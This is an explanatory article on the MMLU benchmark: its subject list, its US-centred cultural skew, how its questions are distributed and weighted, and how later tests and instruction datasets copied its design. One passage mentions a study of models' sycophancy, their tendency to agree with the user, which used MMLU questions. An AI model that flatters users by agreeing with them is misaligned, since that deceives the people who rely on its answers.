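# Balanced subject coverage in instruction datasets: the design taken from MMLU and what it supports

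## What MMLU is and why its design was copied

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test of language models in 57 subjects, including abstract algebra, US history, nutrition and professional law. Dan Hendrycks and six co-authors released it in September 2020. Within a few years, nearly every developer was reporting an MMLU score for each new model, and other researchers had begun to copy the test's design, in which one dataset covers many fields with a guaranteed number of questions in each. The copies include newer tests and some of the data that developers use to train models.

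A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, including Wikipedia, books and websites. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from this stage, called pretraining. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. In few-shot prompting, researchers test a model without further training by putting a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting uses no examples.

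Other kinds of training come after pretraining. An instruction dataset is a collection of requests or questions, usually with example answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to imitate these answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts questions and receives a reward when a program verifies that its final answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a prominent example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes its training as comparing groups of the model's own outputs against predefined rules.

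### The test as published

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 15,908 four-option questions. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, material for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The difficulty ranges from elementary school to professional exams. Some fields appear at more than one level, so high school psychology and professional psychology count as two of the 57 subjects. The subjects fall into four broad groups: STEM, humanities, social sciences and other.

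MMLU includes five questions per subject as solved examples for few-shot prompting and another 1,540 for adjusting a model's settings. The rest form the test set, which has 14,079 questions according to the paper and 14,042 in the copy researchers use today. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people have, and some have many more.

An MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject, followed by up to five solved questions and then the new one. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because it makes scoring simple. Other researchers had proposed judging models on text they write freely, but such text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

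The questions vary in how much reasoning they require. One is about the number of chromosomes in a human somatic cell, and a model only needs to have stored the number 46 to answer it. (GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI model of the time, chose 23 with 97.5% confidence.) Another, from high school mathematics, gives exchange rates between three invented units, daps, yaps and baps, and the task is to convert 42 baps into daps. A model can't have stored that answer as a fact about the world, so it has to do two conversions.

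### What it replaced, and what it was for

MMLU was created because there was a shortage of hard benchmarks. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and the top models passed the human score within a year. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, and models passed the human score about as quickly. Commonsense tests were also becoming too easy. By 2020, the best models were close to human accuracy on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

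Hendrycks and colleagues thought that these tests missed most of what the models had been trained on. Linguistic tests cover skill with language, and commonsense tests cover abilities that almost every child has. Pretraining text also includes a great deal of law, medicine and physics, which hardly any benchmark covered. They therefore designed MMLU to measure "knowledge acquired during pretraining" across subjects that people have to study to learn.

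That aim explains why the test, unusually, has no large training set. Earlier benchmarks usually came with thousands of practice questions, and researchers trained a model on those before testing it. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that people do not learn a subject this way. Their example is American law, where one legal encyclopedia has 164 volumes but fewer than 5,000 questions from the multistate bar exam are available. They also trained RoBERTa, a small model of the period, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% in professional law. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score only to 36.1%.

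Later evidence fits MMLU's stated aim of measuring knowledge from pretraining. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares how well 80 pretrained models compress scientific papers and computer code, which is a direct measure of how well they predict that text. The models that compressed it best also tended to score highest on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (negative because a lower compression figure is better). Larger models do better at both, so the correlation cannot prove that MMLU measures only pretraining knowledge, but a test of something unrelated to pretraining would be very unlikely to produce it.

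### Scores in 2020 and in 2026

Random guessing among four options gives 25%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9% with few-shot prompting and about 37.7% with no examples. Its three smaller versions, the largest with 13 billion parameters, stayed near 25%. The best score in the 2020 paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% without special knowledge of the subjects.

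The paper estimates expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, a figure long cited as "the human level". The estimate is less precise than one decimal place implies. For exams with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the others, they made what they call an educated guess.

GPT-3 was far below that level in every subject, and its results were uneven, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were in STEM and involved a lot of mathematics or calculation.

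The gap closed in about four years. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists scores of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. The o1 score is above the expert estimate. In October 2026, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six more recent models in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 94.4%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 93.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 92.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7%. Each figure comes from a single run.

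These scores have little room to improve. Annotators who checked 5,700 questions by hand in 2024 estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording, so a model that answered everything correctly would still lose points.

Researchers often call MMLU saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score yet observed. By that definition MMLU looks nearly but not fully saturated, since the six models that Li and colleagues tested still range from 87.5% to 94.4%. But small differences mean little, particularly between scores from different publishers. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, re-ran the test on 25 models with standardized prompts and found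 scores that differed by up to five points from those the developers had reported. The prompting method can matter even more. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary few-shot prompting and 90.04% with a more elaborate technique, and Google compared the higher score with GPT-4's ordinary few-shot score.

Some developers have stopped publishing MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and attributes this largely to a move towards harder tests, though a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or positioning. Stanford HAI still describes MMLU as a widely cited measure of broad knowledge, and Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) uses it to compare countries. Other people still use MMLU's design,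 although the test is no longer useful for ranking the best models.

### Three ways of borrowing the design

MMLU's design has been copied most visibly in newer tests. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. It started from MMLU's questions, removed the trivial and faulty ones, and added harder, mostly scientific material from a website of STEM problems and two existing collections. It also raised the number of options from four to ten. Other tests apply the design to other languages. C-Eval covers 52 disciplines with questions from Chinese exams, while MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into 14 languages. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) does the same on a small scale for Latvian and for Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, and keeps MMLU's four groups.

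Researchers also use MMLU as a source of varied questions for experiments that have little to do with ranking models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, draws 20 MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 1,140 in all. Using the subject list as a sampling frame keeps the result from depending on one topic. Other studies regroup the subjects. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), which examines where the answers of reasoning models come from, sorts all 57 into eight categories, and *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) sorts a sample of them into four domains. The two schemes place formal logic differently, one with mathematics and the other with history and philosophy.

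Of the ways MMLU's design has been borrowed, its use in training data departs furthest from the original purpose. The developer starts with a list of subjects and writes or generates instructions and answers for each one, so that the dataset covers the whole list. *TIBSTC-CoT* (2025) is one such instruction dataset, meant to teach chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *TIBSTC-CoT* reports its entries by subject, with 668 in world history, for example, and 626 in Chinese history. The social sciences have 7,078 entries in total, and a general category that includes ethics, logic, sports and driving has 8,602.

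A more literal version uses MMLU's own questions. *Can LoRA Fusion Support Cross-Domain Tasks in Cloud-Edge Collaboration?* (2026) splits the humanities, social science and STEM questions into training, validation and test sets, adapts models to each field separately, and then tests on 1,500 new questions that combine two fields. Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately left out a training set, to measure what models had learned from pretraining alone. The later paper uses their subject list to organize training data as well as tests.

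### The argument for borrowing

There are modest practical reasons to copy MMLU. Its format is easy to score, its results break down by subject, and a new test on the same plan is easy to compare with the old one. But the case for broad and balanced coverage usually reaches further than convenience. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The subject list represents the knowledge that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subjects as ones that people learn and have incentives to learn, and a dataset that covers such a list is supposed to stand in for educated knowledge in general.

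2. The distribution over the list is balanced. No field takes so large a share of the questions that it drowns out the others, and none has so small a share that its presence is a formality.

3. Training with that coverage improves ability and not only scores. A model trained on instructions from every subject becomes better at those subjects, including on questions that differ in form and source from its training data.

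4. Success shows reasoning as well as recall. Recall means retrieving a stored fact, definition or known answer. Reasoning means combining facts or rules in steps that were not stored as a ready answer. According to the 2020 paper, high accuracy on MMLU requires both "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability". The description that Our World in Data reproduces is more restrained, and lists recall of facts, application of definitions and "light reasoning".

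If all four hold, a test with broad and balanced coverage measures reasoning as well as knowledge, and an instruction dataset with the same coverage helps a model learn both.

The three borrowings rely on these premises to different degrees. A set of prompts for an experiment on sycophancy needs little more than a reasonable spread of topics, since nobody uses accuracy on those prompts to judge what the model can do. A new test needs a representative list, a defensible balance and questions that call for reasoning, but it requires no assumption about training. Someone who builds training data subject by subject, then cites a higher score on an MMLU-style test as proof that the model reasons better, needs all four premises.

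## How benchmarks divide knowledge into subjects

The case for broad coverage assumes that the subject list represents the knowledge that matters. In choosing MMLU's 57 subjects, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ones that people have to study, and they needed free questions with known answers. They did not base the list on a survey of human knowledge. They mention in passing that an older benchmark for game-playing programs also has 57 Atari games, but they don't otherwise explain the number.

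### MMLU's four groups

Hendrycks and colleagues define each of the four supercategories differently, though the four resemble the faculties of a university. They define the humanities by method, as disciplines that use qualitative analysis and analytic methods "rather than scientific empirical methods". This group has 13 subjects, including philosophy, world religions, three kinds of law and four kinds of history. They define social science by what it studies, human behavior and society, and include 12 subjects in it, from microeconomics to US foreign policy.

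STEM has 19 subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples (physics, computer science, mathematics "and more") rather than a definition, and add that these subjects require knowledge of empirical methods, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to carry out a method). The remaining 13 subjects are in "Other", which holds subjects that do not fit neatly into the first three groups or do not have thousands of freely available questions. Other includes medicine, accounting, marketing, nutrition and a subject called global facts, which covers matters such as poverty rates in different countries.

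These criteria overlap. Economics, for example, often studies human behavior with empirical methods and a good deal of mathematics. The second half of the rule for Other depends on how many questions people have put online, not on content.

The reasons for including particular subjects vary just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues included law because a model that acts in the world has to understand rules and regulations to follow them. They took many of the questions for a subject called moral scenarios from ETHICS, an earlier dataset in which a model predicts how most people would judge an everyday action. They thought that aligning future systems with human values would require high scores in both subjects, and they were worried that the models of 2020 scored close to chance. They chose security studies because it is esoteric and they wanted to find the limits of what a model learns in pretraining.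 These are sensible reasons to put questions on a test, but they do not make the list of subjects a representative sample, because nobody defined the whole that it would have to represent.

### How the supply of exam questions shaped the list

The students who built MMLU gathered existing questions, so they could include a subject only if someone had already written questions about it and published the answers. The subject names reflect where the material came from. Of the 57 names, 25 include a level: one elementary, 14 high school, six college and four professional. The high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement, a US program of college-level courses and exams for high school students. The three high school history subjects (US, European and world) match the three Advanced Placement history exams. The professional psychology questions come from free practice material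 for the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology, a licensing exam.

Splitting a field by level is useful because it can show differences that a single score for the field would hide. GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the model learns topics in a different order from the one in which they are usually taught.

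But splitting fields also means that the 57 subjects cover far fewer than 57 fields. Mathematics appears at three levels, not counting abstract algebra and statistics, and physics appears three times. There is no subject for literature, music, art history, linguistics or education, and electrical engineering is the only branch of engineering. Agriculture falls under a subject called miscellaneous, along with pop culture and Fermi estimation (rough calculation of quantities that nobody has measured). The supply of questions can't explain every gap, since Advanced Placement also has exams in English literature, art history and music theory.

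*SuperGPQA* (2025), a later test of 26,529 graduate-level questions, began with a similar way of collecting questions but abandoned it. At first, crowd workers, who were students at leading Chinese universities, found the source material themselves. Experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and much of the early budget was wasted. Practice-exercise websites were a particular problem because their solutions were often wrong, even when labeled as verified, and models such as GPT-4o frequently reproduced both the wrong answer and the faulty reasoning behind it. The project then allowed only people who had a PhD or were studying for one to choose sources, and they gave priority to textbook problems with worked solutions. MMLU's questions come largely from free practice material, which may explain some of the errors that annotators later found in them.

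### Disputable placements

Formal logic is one of MMLU's humanities subjects. It fits MMLU's definition of the group because logic uses analytic methods and no experiments. However, its questions are about propositions and predicate logic, and answering them is closer to doing algebra than to studying history. The two 2025 regroupings of MMLU's subjects put formal logic in different groups.

MMLU places some related subjects in different categories. Econometrics applies statistics to economic data, with questions on volatility and forecasting, and counts as a social science because of what it studies. High school statistics, which teaches some of the same tools, counts as STEM. Anatomy is in STEM, while clinical knowledge, which includes questions on joints and abdominal examination, is in Other. Medical genetics is also in Other, although high school biology, which covers heredity, is in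 STEM. Human sexuality is a social science, and its listed topics include pregnancy and sexual differentiation.

How subjects are grouped affects the averages for the four groups, which researchers often quote, but not a model's overall score. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 40.8% in the humanities and 50.4% in the social sciences. The gap is partly due to Hendrycks and colleagues counting professional law, one of GPT-3's worst subjects, among the humanities. Many people would call law a social science, and classifying it that way would have narrowed the gap by raising the humanities average and lowering the social science average.

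Later researchers have redrawn the groups. *MMLU-Pro* merges the 57 subjects into 14 to focus on key areas of knowledge and reduce redundancy. It drops the levels, so high school and professional psychology both become psychology. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, keep the first three groups and divide Other into seven medical subjects, four business subjects and two remaining subjects. No regrouping has become standard, so a "humanities" or "health" score may cover different questions in different papers.

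A category can keep its name even when its content changes. All of MMLU's engineering questions came from electrical engineering. The engineering category in MMLU-Pro also contains many problems from a STEM website that require complicated derivations and multi-step calculations. GPT-4o scored 55.0% in that category, against 72.6% on MMLU-Pro as a whole, and *MMLU-Pro* attributes the low engineering scores largely to the new questions. The category's name alone doesn't justify reading the 55.0% as a measure of how much engineering GPT-4o knew.

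### The units that later tests chose

SuperGPQA started with a list of fields and then looked for questions. It criticizes MMLU and similar tests for concentrating on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and law and neglecting subjects such as agriculture, light industry and the service trades. It divides knowledge into 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields (the "285 graduate disciplines" in its title). It used a comparable number of reference books for each subfield and required at least 50 questions in each. The classification includes veterinary medicine, dance studies, forest engineering and military logistics, none of which is a subject in MMLU.

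A more detailed list of subjects can still reflect one country's curriculum, however. The tree closely resembles the official Chinese catalogue of graduate degrees. Psychology and physical education are fields within education, political science is part of law, and military science is a separate discipline. There are 268 questions on traditional Chinese medicine and 87 on psychology. Literature has separate subfields for classical Chinese, modern Chinese, French and Russian writing, but none for English. MMLU similarly favors the American curriculum, which readers educated in the United States may find harder to notice.

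SuperGPQA also provides unusually direct evidence that the choice of unit matters. It scores each model in four ways, giving equal weight to every question, every subfield, every field or every discipline. Two models in the original results, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rank in a different order depending on the unit.

| What counts equally | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
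|---|---|---|
| 26,529 questions | 55.22% | 48.16% |
| 285 subfields | 54.94% | 51.38% |
| 72 fields | 52.11% | 51.23% |
| 13 disciplines | 48.32% | 53.15% |

Every row is computed from the same answers. Science and engineering make up a large part of the 285 subfields but only two of the 13 disciplines, so a model that is strong in them does relatively worse when scores are averaged over coarser units. OpenAI's model scored 61.72% in science and 36.80% in history, while Anthropic's scored 45.02% and 53.56%. In the last three rows, every subject has equal weight, but which model ranks higher depends on how a subject is defined. A claim that a dataset covers subjects evenly therefore means little unless its designer states which level of the classification counts as a subject.

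*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with no fixed list of subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions sent in questions and chose or invented a subject label for each. The 2,500 published questions carry over a hundred labels, including chess, classical ballet, robotics and poetry. Phan and colleagues combine the labels into eight groups for reporting scores: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computer science and AI, engineering, humanities, and other.

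Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first tried each question on several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached human review. The mix of subjects thus reflects who volunteered and where the models of 2024 were weak. If those models could already answer most of the questions that experts in a field thought of, that field ended up with a small share, however important it is.

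A test's format can determine which subjects it covers, as the treatment of morality shows. MMLU has two subjects on moral questions because its designers thought such questions crucial. Phan and colleagues told their reviewers to discard every question about what is ethical or unethical. The same instructions require one objectively correct answer and rule out personal interpretation, a standard that moral questions seldom meet. A lower opinion of the topic is an unlikely explanation for the exclusion, because Dan Hendrycks is the first author of the MMLU paper and a senior author of the later one.

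The two best-known Chinese tests, both from 2023, fall between these approaches. C-Eval takes its 52 disciplines mostly from official lists. It covers the standard school subjects, at least one college subject from each of the Ministry of Education's 13 categories of undergraduate majors, and 12 qualifications from the national register of professions. The resulting subjects include Mao Zedong Thought and the work of a tour guide. CMMLU has 67 subjects and goes further into everyday life, with subjects such as Chinese food culture and Chinese driving rules. Some of its correct answers would be wrong in another country.

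Top models now score highly on most of these tests. Longer subject lists and harder questions have delayed this, though probably by less than their designers hoped. GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro in 2024 with 72.6%, and the best models since have scored about 91%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, an undated web page on the history of such benchmarks. On the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark itself, the highest score in early 2025 was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the questions without images. In September 2026 the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. DeepSeek had already reported about 90% on C-Eval and 89% on CMMLU for the base version of its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result in the SuperGPQA paper, 61.82% in February 2025, but that result predates current models by nearly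 two years.

### Whose knowledge the subjects cover

Singh and colleagues made the most careful check of MMLU's cultural content. They drew 50 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 annotators, both paid professionals and volunteers. At least three annotators read each question in English. They marked whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English, and named the culture or region. A mark counted if at least half of the question's annotators gave it.

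By this standard, 792 questions, or 28%, needed at least one of the three kinds of knowledge. Of these, 54.7% needed only regional knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge and 0.5% only knowledge of a dialect, and the rest needed a combination. Among the questions with a single culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture. South Asian culture came next with 4%, and African culture had 1.1%. Among the questions with a single region label, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States and 8% required knowledge of the United Kingdom.

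The share differs enormously between groups, as the counts from Singh and colleagues show.

| Group | Questions checked | Culturally specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| Other (two subjects) | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |

In MMLU's original Other group, 18% of questions would have been culturally specific. That figure is close to the share for business but not to the shares for medicine or the two remaining subjects, which is a good reason to split the group. Econometrics had no culturally specific questions, so by this measure it belongs with related STEM subjects.

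Every question in moral scenarios was culturally specific, because the instructions ask for a judgment by "moral standards in the US". Hendrycks and colleagues included the subject to test whether a model understands human values, but its questions test whether it can predict American ones. American values and human values more broadly may agree on many of the everyday actions described, but a score on this subject can't show where they differ. The annotators also disagreed more on moral scenarios than on any other subject.

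The share in the full test is probably not 28%, because the sample has the same number of questions from every subject, whereas MMLU has far more in some subjects than in others. The 28% also rests on a broad definition of cultural knowledge. More than 80% of the philosophy questions qualified, and MMLU's philosophy subject covers ideas that students in many countries read about, such as skepticism and Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child. A question can be Western in origin without being unfair to a philosophy student in Seoul. Questions on US accounting or state government are a stronger example of unfairness, because a well-educated person elsewhere has no reason to know the answers.

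Singh and colleagues also tested whether the skew changes which model looks best. In each language, they ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, on its culturally specific questions, and on its culturally neutral questions. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the ranking on the neutral questions had an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, totaling 3.7 positions, while the ranking on the culturally specific questions had 5.7 changes, totaling 7.3 positions. They conclude that culturally specific questions distort the rankings.

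Part of that difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The culturally specific set is less than half as large, which makes its rankings noisier. Humanities and social sciences also supply 82% of the culturally specific questions, while STEM supplies 45% of the neutral ones, so a model that moves up on the culturally specific set may just be good at history. Models scored higher on average on the culturally specific questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the easier fields these come from, but they scored lower on them in a smaller version of the test with 200 questions of each kind per language. The counts of American and European questions are solid evidence that the content is skewed, but the evidence that this skew misranks models is weaker.

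### Local exams and the case for a shared list

Translating MMLU changes the language of the questions but not the subjects they cover. The practice is still common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a large collection of benchmarks adapted to run in one system, includes MMMLU, whose 210,630 items are MMLU's test questions in 15 languages, including English. A model tested in Swahili or Yoruba therefore gets questions about the American Civil War and the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's program of social reforms. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who tune their models to translated versions of MMLU will also fit them to its cultural assumptions.

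Other researchers have built tests from local exams instead. C-Eval and CMMLU did this for China. KMMLU, a Korean test from 2024, has 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, all from exams originally written in Korean. ArabicMMLU, from the same year, has 14,575 questions from school exams in countries across North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. In tests like these, both the list of subjects and the facts that count as correct come from the place where people speak the language.

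Benchmarks built from local exams are poorly suited to comparison across languages. If a model scores 80% on an English test and 65% on a Korean one with different questions, the Korean exams may be harder. With a translated test, the questions are the same, so a difference in scores has fewer possible causes, though poor translation is one of them. In Singh and colleagues' project, human reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked. Finding out whether a model is worse in Yoruba than in English requires a shared set of questions, but questions from Nigerian exams would be more informative about whether the model is useful to a student in Lagos.

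The annotation results also support using a shared subject list for much of what MMLU covers. Nearly 98% of the STEM questions and 95% of the medical ones needed no knowledge of a particular place or culture. Chemistry courses in different countries, for example, teach much the same reactions. A shared list also lets researchers compare models over years and find fields in which a model is unexpectedly weak. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the questions, labeling the culturally specific ones and reporting results on those separately from the rest.

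The assumption that MMLU's subject list represents the knowledge that matters is therefore much safer for some groups of subjects than for others. In science and medicine, the subjects are a fair selection of what universities teach in most countries, although they include little engineering. In the humanities and much of the social sciences, they are closer to what American students must know for exams, and whole fields such as literature and music are missing. Neither MMLU nor its successors cover much knowledge that people don't test with written questions, such as how to run a farm or repair a roof.

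The skew toward the United States is partly in the names of the subjects and partly in the questions filed under them. A designer who borrows the list for an instruction dataset can make "high school government and politics" about the institutions of India or Kenya without changing the list. But to serve users outside the United States, the designer would have to replace "high school US history" and "US foreign policy" with other subjects.

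## What a balanced distribution is and how designers choose one

A list of subjects determines what a dataset covers, but not how many questions each subject gets or how much each one counts. The second premise of the argument for broad coverage is that the distribution over the list is balanced, so that no field dominates and none has only a token presence. "Balanced" can mean at least three things, and a dataset can be balanced in one sense but not another.

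A dataset with equal counts has the same number of questions in every subject. With equal weights, every subject contributes the same amount to the final score, however many questions it has. With proportional shares, each subject's size matches a quantity outside the dataset, such as how many people work in the field or how often users ask about it. Proportional datasets are usually very uneven. For example, one based on employment would have far more questions on nursing than on astronomy, because far more people work in nursing.

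In a test, the number of questions in a subject mainly affects how precisely the test measures accuracy in that subject. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 4 percentage points on 100 questions and about 1 point on 1,500. The weights determine how much each subject counts toward the overall score. In an instruction dataset, counts and weights are much harder to separate, because a model gets more practice in subjects with more examples.

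### How MMLU's questions are spread

MMLU has unequal numbers of questions per subject. The only rule Hendrycks and colleagues give is a minimum of 100 test questions per subject. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a tool that runs benchmarks, lists the number for each subject. Professional law has 1,534 questions, or 10.9% of the test, which is almost exactly as many as the fifteen smallest subjects combined. Moral scenarios has 895, miscellaneous 783, professional psychology 612 and high school psychology 545. These five subjects make up 31% of the test. Ten others, including abstract algebra, college chemistry and US foreign policy, have 100 each, and the median subject has 173.

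These counts add up to 14,042. The paper's total is 37 questions higher, which could change any subject's share by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

| Group | Subjects | Questions | Share of subjects | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 19 | 3,153 | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | 22.8% | 33.5% |
| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | 22.8% | 22.1% |

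STEM has a third of MMLU's subjects but less than a quarter of its questions. The humanities have the most questions, but more than half of them come from professional law and moral scenarios. Without those two subjects, the humanities would have the fewest. The five mathematics and statistics subjects have 1,064 questions in total, fewer than professional law alone.

Counting questions also hides differences in length. EvalScope's prompts, each of which includes five solved examples, average 8,077 characters in professional law and 3,212 across the whole test. Professional law therefore makes up about 27% of the prompt text. Length has little effect on a test score, because each question earns one point, but it matters more for instruction datasets, because a model learns from each piece of text it has to predict. Two subjects with the same number of examples can get very different amounts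 of training if the answers in one are ten times as long.

MMLU's shares do not follow an outside standard. Hendrycks and colleagues name none, and it is hard to think of one that would give professional law fifteen times as many questions as college chemistry. MMLU is still balanced in a weaker sense. Law, including international law and jurisprudence, has a large share of the questions, at 12.6%, but does not dominate the test. The smallest subjects have enough questions to show a serious weakness, though not enough to separate two models that are a few points apart.

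### Different averages from the same answers

Changing the weights in an overall score can correct for unequal counts. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in every STEM subject and 70% in every other subject. If STEM has a weight w, the model's overall score is 90w + 70(1 − w). A second model scores 70% in every STEM subject and 90% in every other subject.

| What counts equally | STEM's weight | Model stronger in STEM | Model stronger elsewhere |
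|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 questions | 22.5% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 supercategories | 25.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| 57 subjects | 33.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| STEM and everything else | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The models' answers are the same in every row. The second model leads by 11 points with the question-weighted average and by 6.7 points with the subject-weighted average, and the two models tie if STEM and non-STEM count equally. Real models are rarely this lopsided, but the effect also appears in real rankings. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) reports that those rankings follow non-STEM accuracy more closely than STEM accuracy.

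The choice between weighting questions equally and weighting subjects equally matters less for a model with a smaller gap between STEM and other subjects. The two averages differ by about a ninth of that gap, so a model that is 5 points better in STEM scores roughly half a point higher when subjects count equally. A weakness in one large subject can make a bigger difference. A model that scores 60% in professional law and 90% in every other subject averages 86.7% if every question counts equally and 89.5% if every subject does.

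Hendrycks and colleagues label their published averages "average weighted accuracy", and the figures are consistent with weighting each group's score by its number of questions. That weighting gives averages of 43.8% for GPT-3 and 48.8% for UnifiedQA, close to the published 43.9% and 48.9%. Plain means of the four group scores would be 44.2% and 49.3%.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analyzes the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU, criticizes pooling all the questions. It argues that subjects differ so much in their number of questions that raw totals are not a fair summary. It adds that good weights are hard to assign, because subjects also differ in how difficult their questions are and how much that difficulty varies. If every model scores 90% in a subject, that subject cannot change the models' ranking, whatever its weight.

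Giving groups equal weight makes an average less precise when some groups are small, because the average then depends heavily on a few questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports both kinds of average for its models. Its smallest groups have 10 items, so one more correct answer raises the group's score by 10 points. In its largest group, which has 484 items on recognizing characters, one more correct answer adds 0.21 points.

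MMLU's minimum of 100 questions per subject keeps this problem small. At 80% accuracy in every subject, the standard error is 0.34 points for the question-weighted average and 0.41 for the subject-weighted one. Giving every subject equal weight therefore makes the result about as precise as a pooled average over 9,500 questions instead of 14,042. That loss of precision seems modest, so it is a poor reason to prefer MMLU's question-weighted score.

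### A measure of evenness

A single number can summarize how evenly a dataset spreads its questions. The effective number of subjects is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²),

where each p is one subject's share of the questions and k is the number of subjects. With two subjects at 50% each, the sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the effective number is 2. With shares of 90% and 10%, the sum is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2, so the dataset is not much more varied than one with a single subject. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

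*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) selects 100 weighted questions to stand in for all of MMLU. It uses a related quantity for individual questions, called the effective sample size. A value of 0.50 means, informally, that only half of the questions influence the average.

MMLU's 57 subjects have an effective number of 29.9, meaning that its questions are about as concentrated as those of a test with 30 subjects of equal size. Professional law accounts for much of this concentration, and the other 56 subjects alone have an effective number of 37.0.

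The effective number depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which subjects have them, so it can stay the same while a dataset changes a great deal. MMLU-Pro is an example. Its designers merged MMLU's subjects into 14 disciplines, then ran eight small models (6 to 13 billion parameters each) on the questions. They discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. Next they added the new, mostly scientific problems, and experts removed unsuitable questions. The following figures are based on the counts in *MMLU-Pro*.

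| | MMLU in 14 disciplines | After removing easy questions | Final MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 13,937 | 8,051 | 12,032 |
| Effective number of disciplines | 9.7 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.6% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| Engineering | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| Law | 12.6% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| Philosophy | 14.4% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| History | 6.7% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
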